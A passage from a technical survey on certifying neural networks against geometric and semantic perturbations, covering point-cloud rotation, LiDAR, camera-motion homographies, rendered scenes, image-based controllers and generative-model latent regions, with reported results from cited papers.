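Some designs give only partial invariance to rotation. *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (Li, Bi and Lee, 2019) handles a finite set of rotations exactly, so the angles in between would still need a certificate. Even exact invariance to rotation does not guarantee robustness to twisting, tapering or noise.

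These designs also have to be in place before training. For networks already in use, *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) searches for a rotation that returns each input to a familiar orientation. The search can fail, so it provides no guarantee by itself. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares built-in invariance with robustness learned in training, and finds that the learned robustness extends to some other changes but not all.

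### Laser scanners on the road

Recent work on LiDAR detectors mostly measures failures, and none of the results below is a proof of robustness. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests six detectors with perturbations of increasing severity, because a single successful attack could mean either that the detector is weak or that the attack is strong. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that newer detectors are much more accurate than older ones on clean data but still fragile under attack, even for objects close to the car. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), training on simulated extreme weather raised one detector's average precision on corrupted data by 3.32 points.

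3DCertify and TPC are still far from this setting. Their tests use single objects with at most a few thousand points, whereas a road scan contains many objects and on the order of 100,000 points. Both also assume that the same points are present before and after the transformation. When a real car turns, the scanner's pulses hit different places on its surface, and some parts come into view while others disappear, so a certificate for the rotated original points does not cover the new scan.

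## Camera motion and rendered scenes

A moving camera raises the same difficulty as a laser scanner on a turning car, because some surfaces come into view and others disappear. Nearer objects also shift more in the image than distant ones. If a pinhole camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by t, the image of a point at depth Z shifts by ft/Z pixels. With f = 500 and t = 0.1 metres, an object 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels and one 50 metres away shifts by 1 pixel. A 2D shift or rotation of the original image cannot reproduce these depth-dependent shifts or show what the nearer object was hiding.

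Rotating the camera about its own centre is simpler than moving it to a new position. Each line of sight still meets the same surface first, so the change in the image doesn't depend on depth, and new content enters only at the edges.

To bound the effect of moving the camera to a new position, a program needs the depth at every pixel. Researchers have assumed a flat scene, used a 3D model of the scene, or, for simulated control tasks, described how each object moves in the picture.

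### Flat scenes

On a flat surface, a point's position in the image determines its depth. If a level camera with a focal length of f pixels is at height z above flat ground, a ground point at depth Z appears fz/Z rows below the horizon, so the ground r rows below the horizon is at depth fz/r. Moving the camera sideways by t shifts that row by rt/z pixels, which shears the image of the ground. For a camera 1.5 metres up that moves by 0.1 metres, the row 100 pixels below the horizon shifts by 6.7 pixels and the row 10 pixels below it by 0.67.

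Durand and colleagues derive the mapping for any plane and any change in the camera's position and orientation. Such a mapping from one view of a plane to another is a homography, and they write it as a 3 × 3 matrix,

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, and the plane has normal n and lies at distance d from the camera. The distance divides only the translation, so a far plane moves less than a near one. If the camera only turns, t is zero, so the formula no longer depends on the plane and holds for scenes of any shape.

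To find the preimage of pixel (u, v), the program multiplies (u, v, 1) by the inverse of H and divides the first two components of the result by the third. This division produces perspective and is not needed for 2D rotation, scaling or shearing. As before, the program then interpolates at the preimage and computes piecewise-linear bounds on the pixel value with the method of Batten and colleagues.

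The derivation assumes that nothing blocks the view of the surface and that the lens distortion is known, so software can remove it. The most obvious applications are road signs, lane markings and runways.

### The yaw formula and its slope limits

Yaw is a turn to the left or right. For a yaw of ψ and an image centre at (x_c, y_c), the preimage of (u, v) is

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

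v₀ = y_c + f · (v − y_c) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ).

If β is the angle between the pixel's line of sight and the camera's axis, then tan β = (u − x_c)/f. The first line then becomes u₀ = x_c + f tan(β + ψ), so turning the camera adds ψ to the angle. The table shows three pixels for f = 40 and a yaw of 5 degrees, with positions measured from the image centre.

| Pixel | Preimage |
|---|---|
| (−10, 10) | (−6.36, 9.82) |
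| (0, 10) | (3.50, 10.04) |
| (10, 10) | (13.80, 10.26) |

The picture shrinks slightly on one side and stretches on the other, as the image of a road sign does when a camera turns. A sideways shift would move all three points by the same distance and leave the second coordinate at 10.

The denominator is zero when β + ψ is 90 degrees. The line of sight is then parallel to the original image plane and never meets it, so there is no preimage. Durand and colleagues call this the critical angle, arctan(f/(u − x_c)), which is 76 degrees for the third pixel. The preimage has no finite Lipschitz constant over any range of angles that includes the critical angle. In their tests, the critical angles were all at least 72 degrees in absolute value, far outside the ranges they verified.

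Inside the allowed range, the horizontal coordinate of the preimage changes by f/cos²(β + ψ) pixels per radian. This rate is lowest where β + ψ = 0 and rises on both sides, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The vertical rate is also largest in magnitude at one end. For the third pixel and yaws from 0 to 5 degrees, the maximum rates are 44.8 pixels per radian horizontally and 3.5 vertically. If neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by at most 1, the pixel value can therefore change by at most 48.3 per radian, or 0.84 per degree.

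### Corrections to the piecewise-linear code

The search for the worst violation needs an upper limit on how fast the violation can change, which depends on the slopes of both the pixel value and the fitted line. If the pixel value can rise by up to 0.84 per degree while the line falls by 0.2 per degree, the violation can change by up to 1.04 per degree. A program that counts only the pixel's slope may discard a piece of the range that contains the worst violation, and the final bound may then be unsound.

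Durand and colleagues found this omission in the piecewise-linear code and corrected it in April 2026, along with a missing term in the bilinear interpolation. They had already fixed a half-pixel offset in the gradients. They do not report whether any of these errors affected a published certificate.

They also made the code faster, mainly by processing pixels in parallel and by halving the range from the first step of the search. For 2D rotations of 5 degrees, the time to bound one image fell from 88 to 7 seconds on MNIST and from 910 to 99 seconds on CIFAR-10. At 20 degrees, the time on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 891 to 531 seconds, and the area between the bounds shrank by about 7 per cent.

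### Certified rates for each kind of motion

Durand and colleagues used the complete verifier VENUS to test seven networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. They treated each image as a flat picture that the camera views from a new pose. Rotations ranged from 0 to 5 degrees and movements from 0 to 1 metre. The table gives the percentage of images certified, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

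| Motion | MNIST 256×2 | MNIST 256×4 | MNIST 256×6 | CIFAR-10 base | CIFAR-10 wide | CIFAR-10 deep | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 63 | 48 | 69 | 73 (11) | 57 (4) | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 4 | 2 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 2 (4) | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 15 | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 1 (4) | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 52 | 40 | 21 | 19 (33) | 9 (13) | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 74 | 62 | 83 | 85 (3) | 71 (4) | 0 |
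| Vertical | 53 | 53 | 42 | 24 | 33 (28) | 13 (18) | 0 |

Verification timed out 178 times across the six motions on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, and the paper doesn't break this total down by motion. The average verification time on GTSRB was 5,324 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the smallest MNIST network and 41 seconds for the base CIFAR-10 network.

Roll (tilting the camera about its own axis) is exactly a 2D rotation, and sideways movement is exactly a shear. Durand and colleagues suggest that these two have the highest rates because training commonly includes such changes and because pixel noise approximates them better. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vertical movement is just as simple. Under the same assumptions, it only stretches the picture from top to bottom, yet the base CIFAR-10 network has a rate of 24 per cent for vertical movement and 83 per cent for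 sideways movement.

The one-metre ranges are hard to interpret without knowing the camera's height. The effect of a sideways movement depends on its ratio to that height, so moving one metre changes the image severely for a camera one metre above the ground but only slightly for one a hundred metres up.

### Wider ranges and different padding

The certified rate falls quickly as the range of yaw grows. These are the results for the smallest MNIST network.

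| Yaw, from 0° to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (%) | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy for wide ranges but report no results with it. Without splitting, the pixel bounds become looser at larger angles, which contributes to the drop, but some images may also really fail at those angles.

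The choice of padding rule also matters, as these percentages of images certified for yaw on CIFAR-10 show.

| Yaw | Black | Grey | Repeat border pixels | Reflect | Wrap round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 0° to 5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Repeating or reflecting the border gives a more natural picture than adding a black or grey strip, and Durand and colleagues attribute the higher rates to this more natural look. A black or grey strip also makes pixel values change abruptly as it moves, which loosens the bounds, so part of the difference may come from the verification method instead of the network. None of the five rules fills the area with what a real camera would have recorded.

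### What a rate of 0 per cent means

The traffic sign network's certified rate of 0 per cent does not show that the network fails on any sign. VENUS ran out of time before reaching a conclusion on 178 of the 600 combinations of image and motion. For the other 422, it presumably found a counterexample within the piecewise-linear bounds, but as with 2D shearing, such a counterexample may be an image that no camera pose produces.

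Durand and colleagues do not report running the networks on the true views from the poses in the counterexamples. They describe the networks as highly vulnerable to 3D motion and may well be right, but uncertified images alone cannot show this.

A low rate still matters to anyone who needs a proof. At these settings, the method cannot prove for any test image that the traffic sign network tolerates a yaw of up to 5 degrees.

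### A runway classifier

The same caution applies to the aviation test, in which a small residual network detects whether a runway is visible in a 32 × 32 image. Durand and colleagues trained it on images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, with random rotations and perspective distortions, but did not train it for certification. They left out images with very small runways to keep the two classes distinct. The network classified 594 of the 656 test images correctly, missed 26 runways, and detected 36 that were not there.

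Of the correctly classified images, 16 per cent were certified for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

The first figure is surprisingly low for such a small movement. If the camera is 100 metres above the ground, raising it by 10 centimetres moves a point 16 rows from the image centre by only 0.016 pixels. Such a change seems very unlikely to alter the network's answer for most images. The assumed height may have been much smaller, or the bounds may have been too loose. In the benchmark tests, the search for the worst violation had a tolerance of 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The same tolerance here would add that much slack to each pixel's bounds however little the camera moved, which could make the proof fail for a network not trained against pixel noise.

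### Smoothing with a point cloud of the scene

Unlike a flat surface, a room full of furniture has parts that the camera cannot see until it moves, so a program needs a 3D model that includes them. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a dense cloud of coloured points. To generate a view, the program projects every point onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it, so nearer points hide farther ones.

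An earlier method by Hu and colleagues, camera motion smoothing, takes a vote over views from random camera poses. Every sample needs a new view, so using the classifier requires moving the camera or generating thousands of images. Their newer method instead adds random noise to the pixels of a single image. As in TSS, it takes votes at a grid of poses, and they prove that every view in between is close enough to one on the grid.

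The proof relies on the fact that, under this projection, a pixel keeps its colour as the camera moves until a different point becomes the nearest one, when the colour changes abruptly. Hu and colleagues find the shortest stretch of motion over which any point occupies any pixel, and space the grid views no farther apart than that. Each pixel of an intermediate view then has the same colour as in one of the two neighbouring grid views.

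If the grid views are a and b and the intermediate view is x, every pixel of x matches a or b, so

‖x − a‖² + ‖x − b‖² = ‖a − b‖².

At least one of the terms on the left is no more than half the total, so x is within ‖a − b‖/√2 of a grid view. For example, if a and b differ by 0.5 in eight pixel values, their squared distance is 2 and x is within 1 of a or b. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the vote at both grid poses stays the same within that distance if the winning class has a probability above 0.977 at each pose.

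The tests used MetaRoom, a dataset of 20 kinds of indoor object in scenes with complete point clouds. The table gives results for movement along the viewing direction, as percentages of test images. The pixel-wise classifiers include a model that removes noise from the image before classification.

| Method | Views needed for 10 mm | Certified, 10 mm | Certified, 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
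| Pixel-wise, exact grid spacing | 3,500 | 39.2 | 30.0 |
| Pixel-wise, spacing from a Lipschitz constant | 5,100 | 39.2 | 29.2 |
| Pixel-wise, point cloud from one frame | 5,900 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

The paper's abstract reports approximately 80 per cent certified accuracy relative to camera motion smoothing, which corresponds to about 39 per cent of images. Without the noise-removal model, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a range of 10 millimetres and 14.2 per cent for turns of 0.25 degrees about the vertical axis. In a further test without that model, the rate for 100 millimetres was also 14.2 per cent, so widening the range tenfold lowered the rate by only about eight points.

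The one-frame version needs only the points visible from the starting pose, which a depth camera can supply. But it assumes that every unseen point stays behind a visible one and within a few pixels of it throughout the motion, which limits how much of a hidden surface may appear. A camera that moves far enough to see around the edge of a cupboard would break this assumption.

All these certificates cover motion along or around one axis at a time and apply only to the voting classifier. Hu and colleagues also note that they had no outdoor test data and that real cameras do not form images by this kind of projection.

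*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) computes deterministic bounds from a point cloud. It divides the camera's motion finely enough to cover every value each pixel can take, then fits linear bounds with linear programming so that an ordinary verifier can use them.

### Bounds pushed through a renderer

Two newer kinds of scene model, both built from photographs taken at many positions, produce much more realistic images than point clouds. A Gaussian splat scene is a collection of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and opacity at any point in space. In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) compute linear bounds on every image that either kind of model produces over a range of camera poses. Starting from the pose, they apply CROWN's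 linear bounds to each step of the rendering calculation, then pass the resulting pixel bounds to a network verifier.

CROWN handles most of the steps, but rendering Gaussian splats also requires inverting a matrix that describes each splat's shape on the image. The textbook formula divides by a determinant, and uncertainty in the divisor makes the bounds loose. Ji and colleagues instead expand the inverse as a Taylor series around a fixed matrix and bound the remainder. For a single number, this is like approximating 1/(1 + e) by 1 − e, which is off by at most 0.011 when e is between −0.1 and 0.1. In a 2 × 2 example from the paper, the bounds were 1.22 wide with the textbook formula and 0.70 wide with the series, compared with a width of 0.66 from sampling.

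The renderer also sorts the blobs by depth, because near blobs hide far ones. The order can change as the camera moves. Suppose a red blob of opacity 0.8 and a blue one of opacity 0.5 overlap at a pixel. If red is in front, the pixel's red value is 0.8. If blue is in front, half the light from the red blob gets through, and the value is 0.4. A program that bounds the first and second places in the sorted list separately allows the red blob to occupy both, which gives a red value of 0.96.

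Ji and colleagues avoid sorting. They compute how much of blob i remains visible as

∏ (1 − aⱼ · sᵢⱼ),

where aⱼ is the opacity of blob j at that pixel and sᵢⱼ is 1 if j is nearer than i and 0 otherwise. In the example, the red value is 0.8 · (1 − 0.5s), which stays between 0.4 and 0.8 even when s could be anything from 0 to 1.

For a NeRF, the sample points along a line of sight have a fixed order, but the opacity of a near point affects the contribution of every point behind it. Bounding those contributions separately ignores that they depend on the same opacities, so the program works from back to front instead. At each point, it replaces the colour so far, p, with ac + (1 − a)p, where a and c are that point's opacity and colour. This gives tighter bounds but takes longer, because the steps must run in sequence.

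The method handles scenes with up to a million blobs. Ji and colleagues report that the computed range of images exceeds the sampled range by at most 3 per cent. The true excess may be smaller, because sampling can miss the most extreme views. The team verified an image classifier, an object detector and a network that estimates position. In one test, the camera circles an aeroplane through 360 degrees. The method identifies the parts of the circle from which the classifier is proven correct and leaves the rest undecided.

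The previous method for whole scenes worked on surfaces made of triangles, computed an interval for each pixel, and allowed the camera to move but not turn. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint with the same main title, reports that its version for Gaussian splats was 2 to 14 times faster than that method without losing precision.

### Controllers that act on images

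When a network steers a machine using camera images, a small error on one image can lead to a slightly wrong action, so the next image is taken from a slightly different position. Certifying each image separately therefore doesn't show where the machine could end up. A reachable set does, because it contains every state the machine could be in after a given number of steps.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, compute such sets for simulated machines seen by a fixed camera. They write one step as

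xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, π(o(xₜ))),

where xₜ is the state (such as positions, angles and speeds), o draws the picture, π is the network that chooses an action, and F gives the motion that follows.

To bound o, the method divides the image into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels. The state determines how each object moves. For example, Acrobot, one of the machines tested, has two arms joined end to end. The image of the first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second arm hangs from the end of the first, so its image rotates by θ₂ and also shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm in pixels.

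DeepG computes linear bounds on each object's colours and mask, and the program then combines the objects. Where an object with mask value m and colour c lies over a background of colour b, the pixel is mc + (1 − m)b. A modified version of CROWN bounds these products and propagates the bounds through the controller to get a range of actions. The program combines that range with the range of current states to bound the next states, which become the starting set for the following step.

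The computed sets can grow even when the real system converges. Suppose a cart is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from its target, and the controller halves the distance at every step. After one step, the true range is 0.5 to 0.6 metres. The actions range from −0.6 to −0.5. If the program combines any state with any action, it computes a range of 0.4 to 0.7, because it allows a cart at 1.0 to make the movement meant for a cart at 1.2. After a second step, it computes 0.05 to 0.5, while the true range is 0.25 to 0.3.

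Estornell and colleagues tested three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and Acrobot. For each task, they trained six-layer fully connected networks on colour images of different sizes. The table lists the time in seconds to compute bounds on the image.

| Image size | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
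| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The time also depends on how uncertain the state is, because DeepG's search takes longer over a wider range of angles.

The reachable sets stayed informative for several steps. Estornell and colleagues compared them with states from sampled runs and found that the gap widened with every step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. The gap also grew faster with 100 × 100 images than with smaller ones. This may be because larger images are harder to bound, but each image size had its own controller, and the one trained on large images may have behaved more erratically.

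Estornell and colleagues do not prove a safety property, such as that the pole never falls. That would require sets that stay tight for as long as the property has to hold. They expect that splitting, or bounding several steps together, would help.

The method also needs an exact rule for drawing the image and a model of the machine's motion. A simulator provides both. With a camera mounted on a vehicle, the whole scene changes with the camera's position, which is harder to describe as a few moving cut-outs. According to Estornell and colleagues, an earlier system for aircraft landing, NNLander-VeriF, derives exact constraints on the image from the camera's pose, but only for rotation combined with translation. Other researchers replace the drawing rule with a learned image generator.

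## Certifying over the latent space of a generative model

No formula gives the pixel values of a face as the head turns, or of a street as snow falls. Researchers can instead train a generative model, a neural network that turns a short vector z into an image. The space of these vectors, called the latent space, often has a few dozen dimensions, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values. As with Semantify-NN's added layers, researchers join the generator g to the classifier f, then verify f(g(z)) for every z in some region of the latent space.

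An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also keeps the encodings close to a normal distribution, so that points between them tend to decode to plausible images. A conditional VAE gives the decoder a second input, such as the original image, so the latent vector only has to describe the change. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

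### Following a line between two encodings

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) verify a line segment in latent space. To imitate a turning head, they encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The points between the two encodings decode to views of the head at intermediate angles.

These views form a curve in pixel space. As with wide rotations in Semantify-NN, any convex set that contains the curve also contains the average of its two ends, which here is an image of two superimposed faces looking in opposite directions.

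Mirman and colleagues' verifier, ApproxLine, follows the segment through the network. A linear layer keeps the segment straight. A ReLU layer bends it wherever one of the layer's inputs crosses zero, so ApproxLine splits it at those points and continues with the straight pieces. An earlier method, ExactLine, gets an exact result by tracking every piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine limits this growth by enclosing groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, which it propagates with interval arithmetic.

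In the paper's example with two neurons, the segment has become a chain of four pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The first three pieces each represent 20 per cent of the original segment, and the last represents 40 per cent. The ReLU layer replaces negative coordinates with 0, which bends the first and third pieces, splitting each in two and making six pieces in total. ApproxLine encloses the first five in a box with corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), which represents 60 per cent of the segment, and keeps the last piece exact.

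Suppose the classifier is correct when the second coordinate is larger than the first. This holds everywhere in the box and on the first 70 per cent of the last piece, so the classifier is correct on exactly 60 + 28 = 88 per cent of the segment. Now suppose it is correct when the second coordinate is above 2.5. The last piece contributes 32 per cent, but the box contains both correct and incorrect points, so it could contribute anything from 0 to 60 per cent. ApproxLine therefore gives limits of 32 and 92 per cent for the correct share, which is actually 82 per cent.

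The main test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, Mirman and colleagues bounded the share of each segment on which the detector's answers stayed the same. On average, the lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and the computation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often exceeded the 60-second limit before reaching the same precision. A convex method proved nothing, and neither did two tighter convex methods in a version of the test on MNIST.

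In the turning-head test, which used one face and four autoencoders, the detector's predictions for at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed correct along the whole segment. In another test, where the segment added a moustache to a face, the predictions provably stayed the same for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". For "no beard", the prediction stayed the same for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the segment.

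These percentages are shares of a line's length in latent space. If the head turns quickly in the middle of the segment and slowly near its ends, 90 per cent of the segment does not correspond to 90 per cent of the angles. A single segment also leaves out every variation that lies off the line, such as the same turn with a different expression. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, calls the verifier GenProve.

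### Learning a set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a region with many dimensions instead of a line. They train a conditional VAE on pairs that consist of an original image x and a changed version of it. The learned set for x is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + u · σ(x), ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation that a network predicts for the latent vector from x alone. A certificate for this set covers every generated image whose u has length at most ε.

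They require two things of a learned set. It must contain a close approximation of the real changed image, with an error of at most some δ, which matters for worst-case robustness. The real changed image must also have a high enough probability when the program draws u at random, which matters for generating training images.

Their first theorem shows that training the VAE well enough satisfies the first condition. Suppose the decoder's squared error, averaged over random latent vectors, is 4.5, and a ball around the centre of the distribution contains 90 per cent of those vectors. Some vector in the ball then has an error of at most 4.5/0.9 = 5, because if every error in the ball were above 5, the average would be above 4.5. During training, the encoder receives both images of a pair, but the set S(x) may depend only on the original, so the theorem enlarges the ball to allow for the difference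 between the two latent distributions.

The theorem applies to any pair on which the VAE reaches the required training scores, but gives no guarantee for unmeasured pairs. δ reaches zero only at a theoretical limit that Wong and Kolter say may be unattainable in practice.

The table gives the mean squared error, on test images, between the real changed image and images from the learned set for three kinds of change. The first combines rotation, scaling and random placement of MNIST digits. The second consists of 12 blurs, weather effects and digital distortions of CIFAR-10 images. The third is a change in lighting, using photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions.

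| Change | Closest image found | Random image | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation, scaling and placement | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The MNIST changes have an exact formula and can supply unlimited training pairs, but the learned set still only approximates them. Wong and Kolter accept that an exact set is always better than a learned one, and use the MNIST case only as a baseline.

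They certify classifiers by applying randomised smoothing to the latent vector u. The program adds random noise to u, decodes each result and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, they chose ε = 28, the smallest radius that contained the encodings of all the validation pairs. Half of the encodings lie within a radius of 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. With the largest noise level, the voting classifier was correct on 86.7 per cent of clean images. Its certified rate was 39.4 per cent at radius 3.9 and zero at 10.2.

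The radius also determines which corruptions a certificate covers, because each type tends to lie at a different distance from the centre. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. The 39.4 per cent rate is therefore evidence about mild blur and compression, but not about the weather effects in the training data.

As with smoothing over rotations, the certification procedure starts from the clean image, but a deployed system receives only the changed one. If the system runs the generator on a foggy image, it adds more fog, and the results generally differ from those in the proof.

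For lighting, the network labels each pixel of a scene with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The smoothed network labelled 30.7 per cent of pixels correctly in the test photographs, and 12.4 per cent were certified at radius 7.35, which is large enough to contain half of the encodings.

### Refining the bounds on the decoder's last layer

Most image decoders end by passing each pixel value through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid has no straight pieces for branch and bound to separate, so linear bounds on it always leave a gap.

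Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, tighten the bounds on sigmoids only where a proof requires it. They train a conditional VAE with Wong and Kolter's method and join it to the classifier. They bound each sigmoid with two lines and run Marabou, a verifier that handles the ReLUs exactly. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the program checks whether each sigmoid's output in the counterexample matches the true function. If they all match, the generator does produce a misclassified image. Otherwise, the program adds tighter bounds at some of the mismatched sigmoids and runs Marabou again.

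Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 2. Its output rises from 0.50 to 0.88 along a curve that stays above the straight line between those two points. With this line as the lower bound, the verifier can assign an output of 0.69 to input 1, where the true value is 0.73. If a counterexample includes this output, the program rules it out by adding a lower bound made of two lines that meet at the true value. The program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round.

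Wu and colleagues first looked for the largest latent radius they could certify within 20 minutes. The table gives averages over 100 correctly classified images for one pair of networks per dataset.

| Change | Linear bounds only | With branch and bound | With refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shear | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

Most of the gain comes from branch and bound on the ReLUs. For shear, refinement adds another 13 per cent to the radius and raises the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. For fog, it adds 5 per cent and raises the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

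The next table gives the number of images certified out of 100 that an ordinarily trained classifier got right.

| Dataset and change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
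| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

A radius of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation of the latent distribution. Even with a single latent dimension, a region of this radius would hold only 8 per cent of the model's probability over possible changes, and a radius of 0.5 would hold 38 per cent. These shares shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The certificates for fog therefore leave out most of the fog the generator can produce.

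The region also differs from a parameter box for rotation, which normally includes zero and therefore the unchanged image. The centre of a conditional VAE's latent distribution decodes to a typical changed image, so a small radius around it probably covers pictures with roughly the average amount of fog, and may contain neither the clear picture nor one with dense fog.

The scale also differs between images, because σ(x) depends on the image. Wu and colleagues note that certified radii are therefore relative to the image and the generator. A radius of 0.2 can mean a slight change under one generator and a large change under another, so the table does not show that the classifier tolerates more blur than shear.

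They also compared training methods on MNIST shear, this time ruling out one wrong class per image. Ordinary training gave 71.6 per cent accuracy on generated images and a certified rate of 62.4 per cent at radius 0.1. Training on images from a generative model raised these to 96.5 and 86.6 per cent. Accuracy on sampled changes was a poor guide to the worst case, as two other methods had nearly equal accuracy on generated images (78.7 and 79.5 per cent) but certified rates of 37.0 and 73.8 per cent.

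### Other designs for the generator

Changing the decoder can avoid the sigmoid problem. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, a framework that represents each kind of change as a direction in latent space. GCERT replaces the decoder's last layer with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. This makes the whole generator piecewise linear, so a program can follow a segment through it exactly, as ExactLine does. Yuan and colleagues report that computing this exact input set has polynomial complexity. An incomplete verifier can still use a generator that is not piecewise linear.

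In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-Based Specifications* (2023), Hanspal and Lomuscio instead attach an invertible encoding head to the classifier. They aim to verify latent sets without the computation usually needed to reconstruct images through a large decoder.

The generators in the experiments above are small by current standards. A diffusion model produces an image by running a large network many times in succession. If one were joined to a classifier, the verifier would have to handle a far deeper network than any of these decoders, and the bounds would loosen at every step.

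### Controllers that receive generated images

An exact rule determines the camera image in the simulated machines that Estornell and colleagues tested, but no such rule exists for an aircraft taxiing on a real runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, train a GAN to produce plausible camera images from the aircraft's state, which in such a setting could be its distance from the centreline and its heading.

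One step of the combined system has the same form as for the simulated machines,

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, π(g(xₜ, z))),

except that the generator g replaces the exact drawing rule. The latent vector z stands for everything apart from the state that affects the picture. Joining g to the controller π gives a network with only a few inputs, so existing tools for controllers that read the state directly can compute where the aircraft could go. Katz and colleagues used this method to obtain safety guarantees for the taxiing problem.

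*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this combination of a conditional GAN and a controller as the state of the art. Another advantage, according to the paper, is that many safety properties concern the state, not the image. A rule such as "stay on the runway" is easy to write in terms of position but almost impossible in terms of pixels. The paper also notes that no established method describes mathematically the full range of images a real system might meet.

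An image that the generator cannot produce can do more harm in closed-loop control than in classification. If a shadow on the runway creates such an image, the controller may choose an action outside the computed range. The aircraft may then leave the reachable set, and the proof no longer applies to any later step. Allowing a different z at every step covers images that change quickly, but only if the generator can produce them.

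### From the latent region to the real change

A certificate over the latent region covers the real change only if the generated set contains every real changed image. If a generator ignores z and always returns the original image, every correctly classified image passes at any radius, although the generator has learned nothing about fog. A weak generator can therefore raise the certified rate. It also makes verification easier, since Mirman and colleagues found that better generators break a segment into more pieces.

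Images can be missing for several reasons. The training pairs may not include some conditions, or the radius may be too small, as with snow in Wong and Kolter's certificates. The training data may also differ from the real change. Wu and colleagues say they study real-world shifts, but they made the changed images with code adapted from a benchmark of artificial corruptions, so their generator imitates synthetic fog. Wong and Kolter's lighting data is better evidence because it consists of real photographs.

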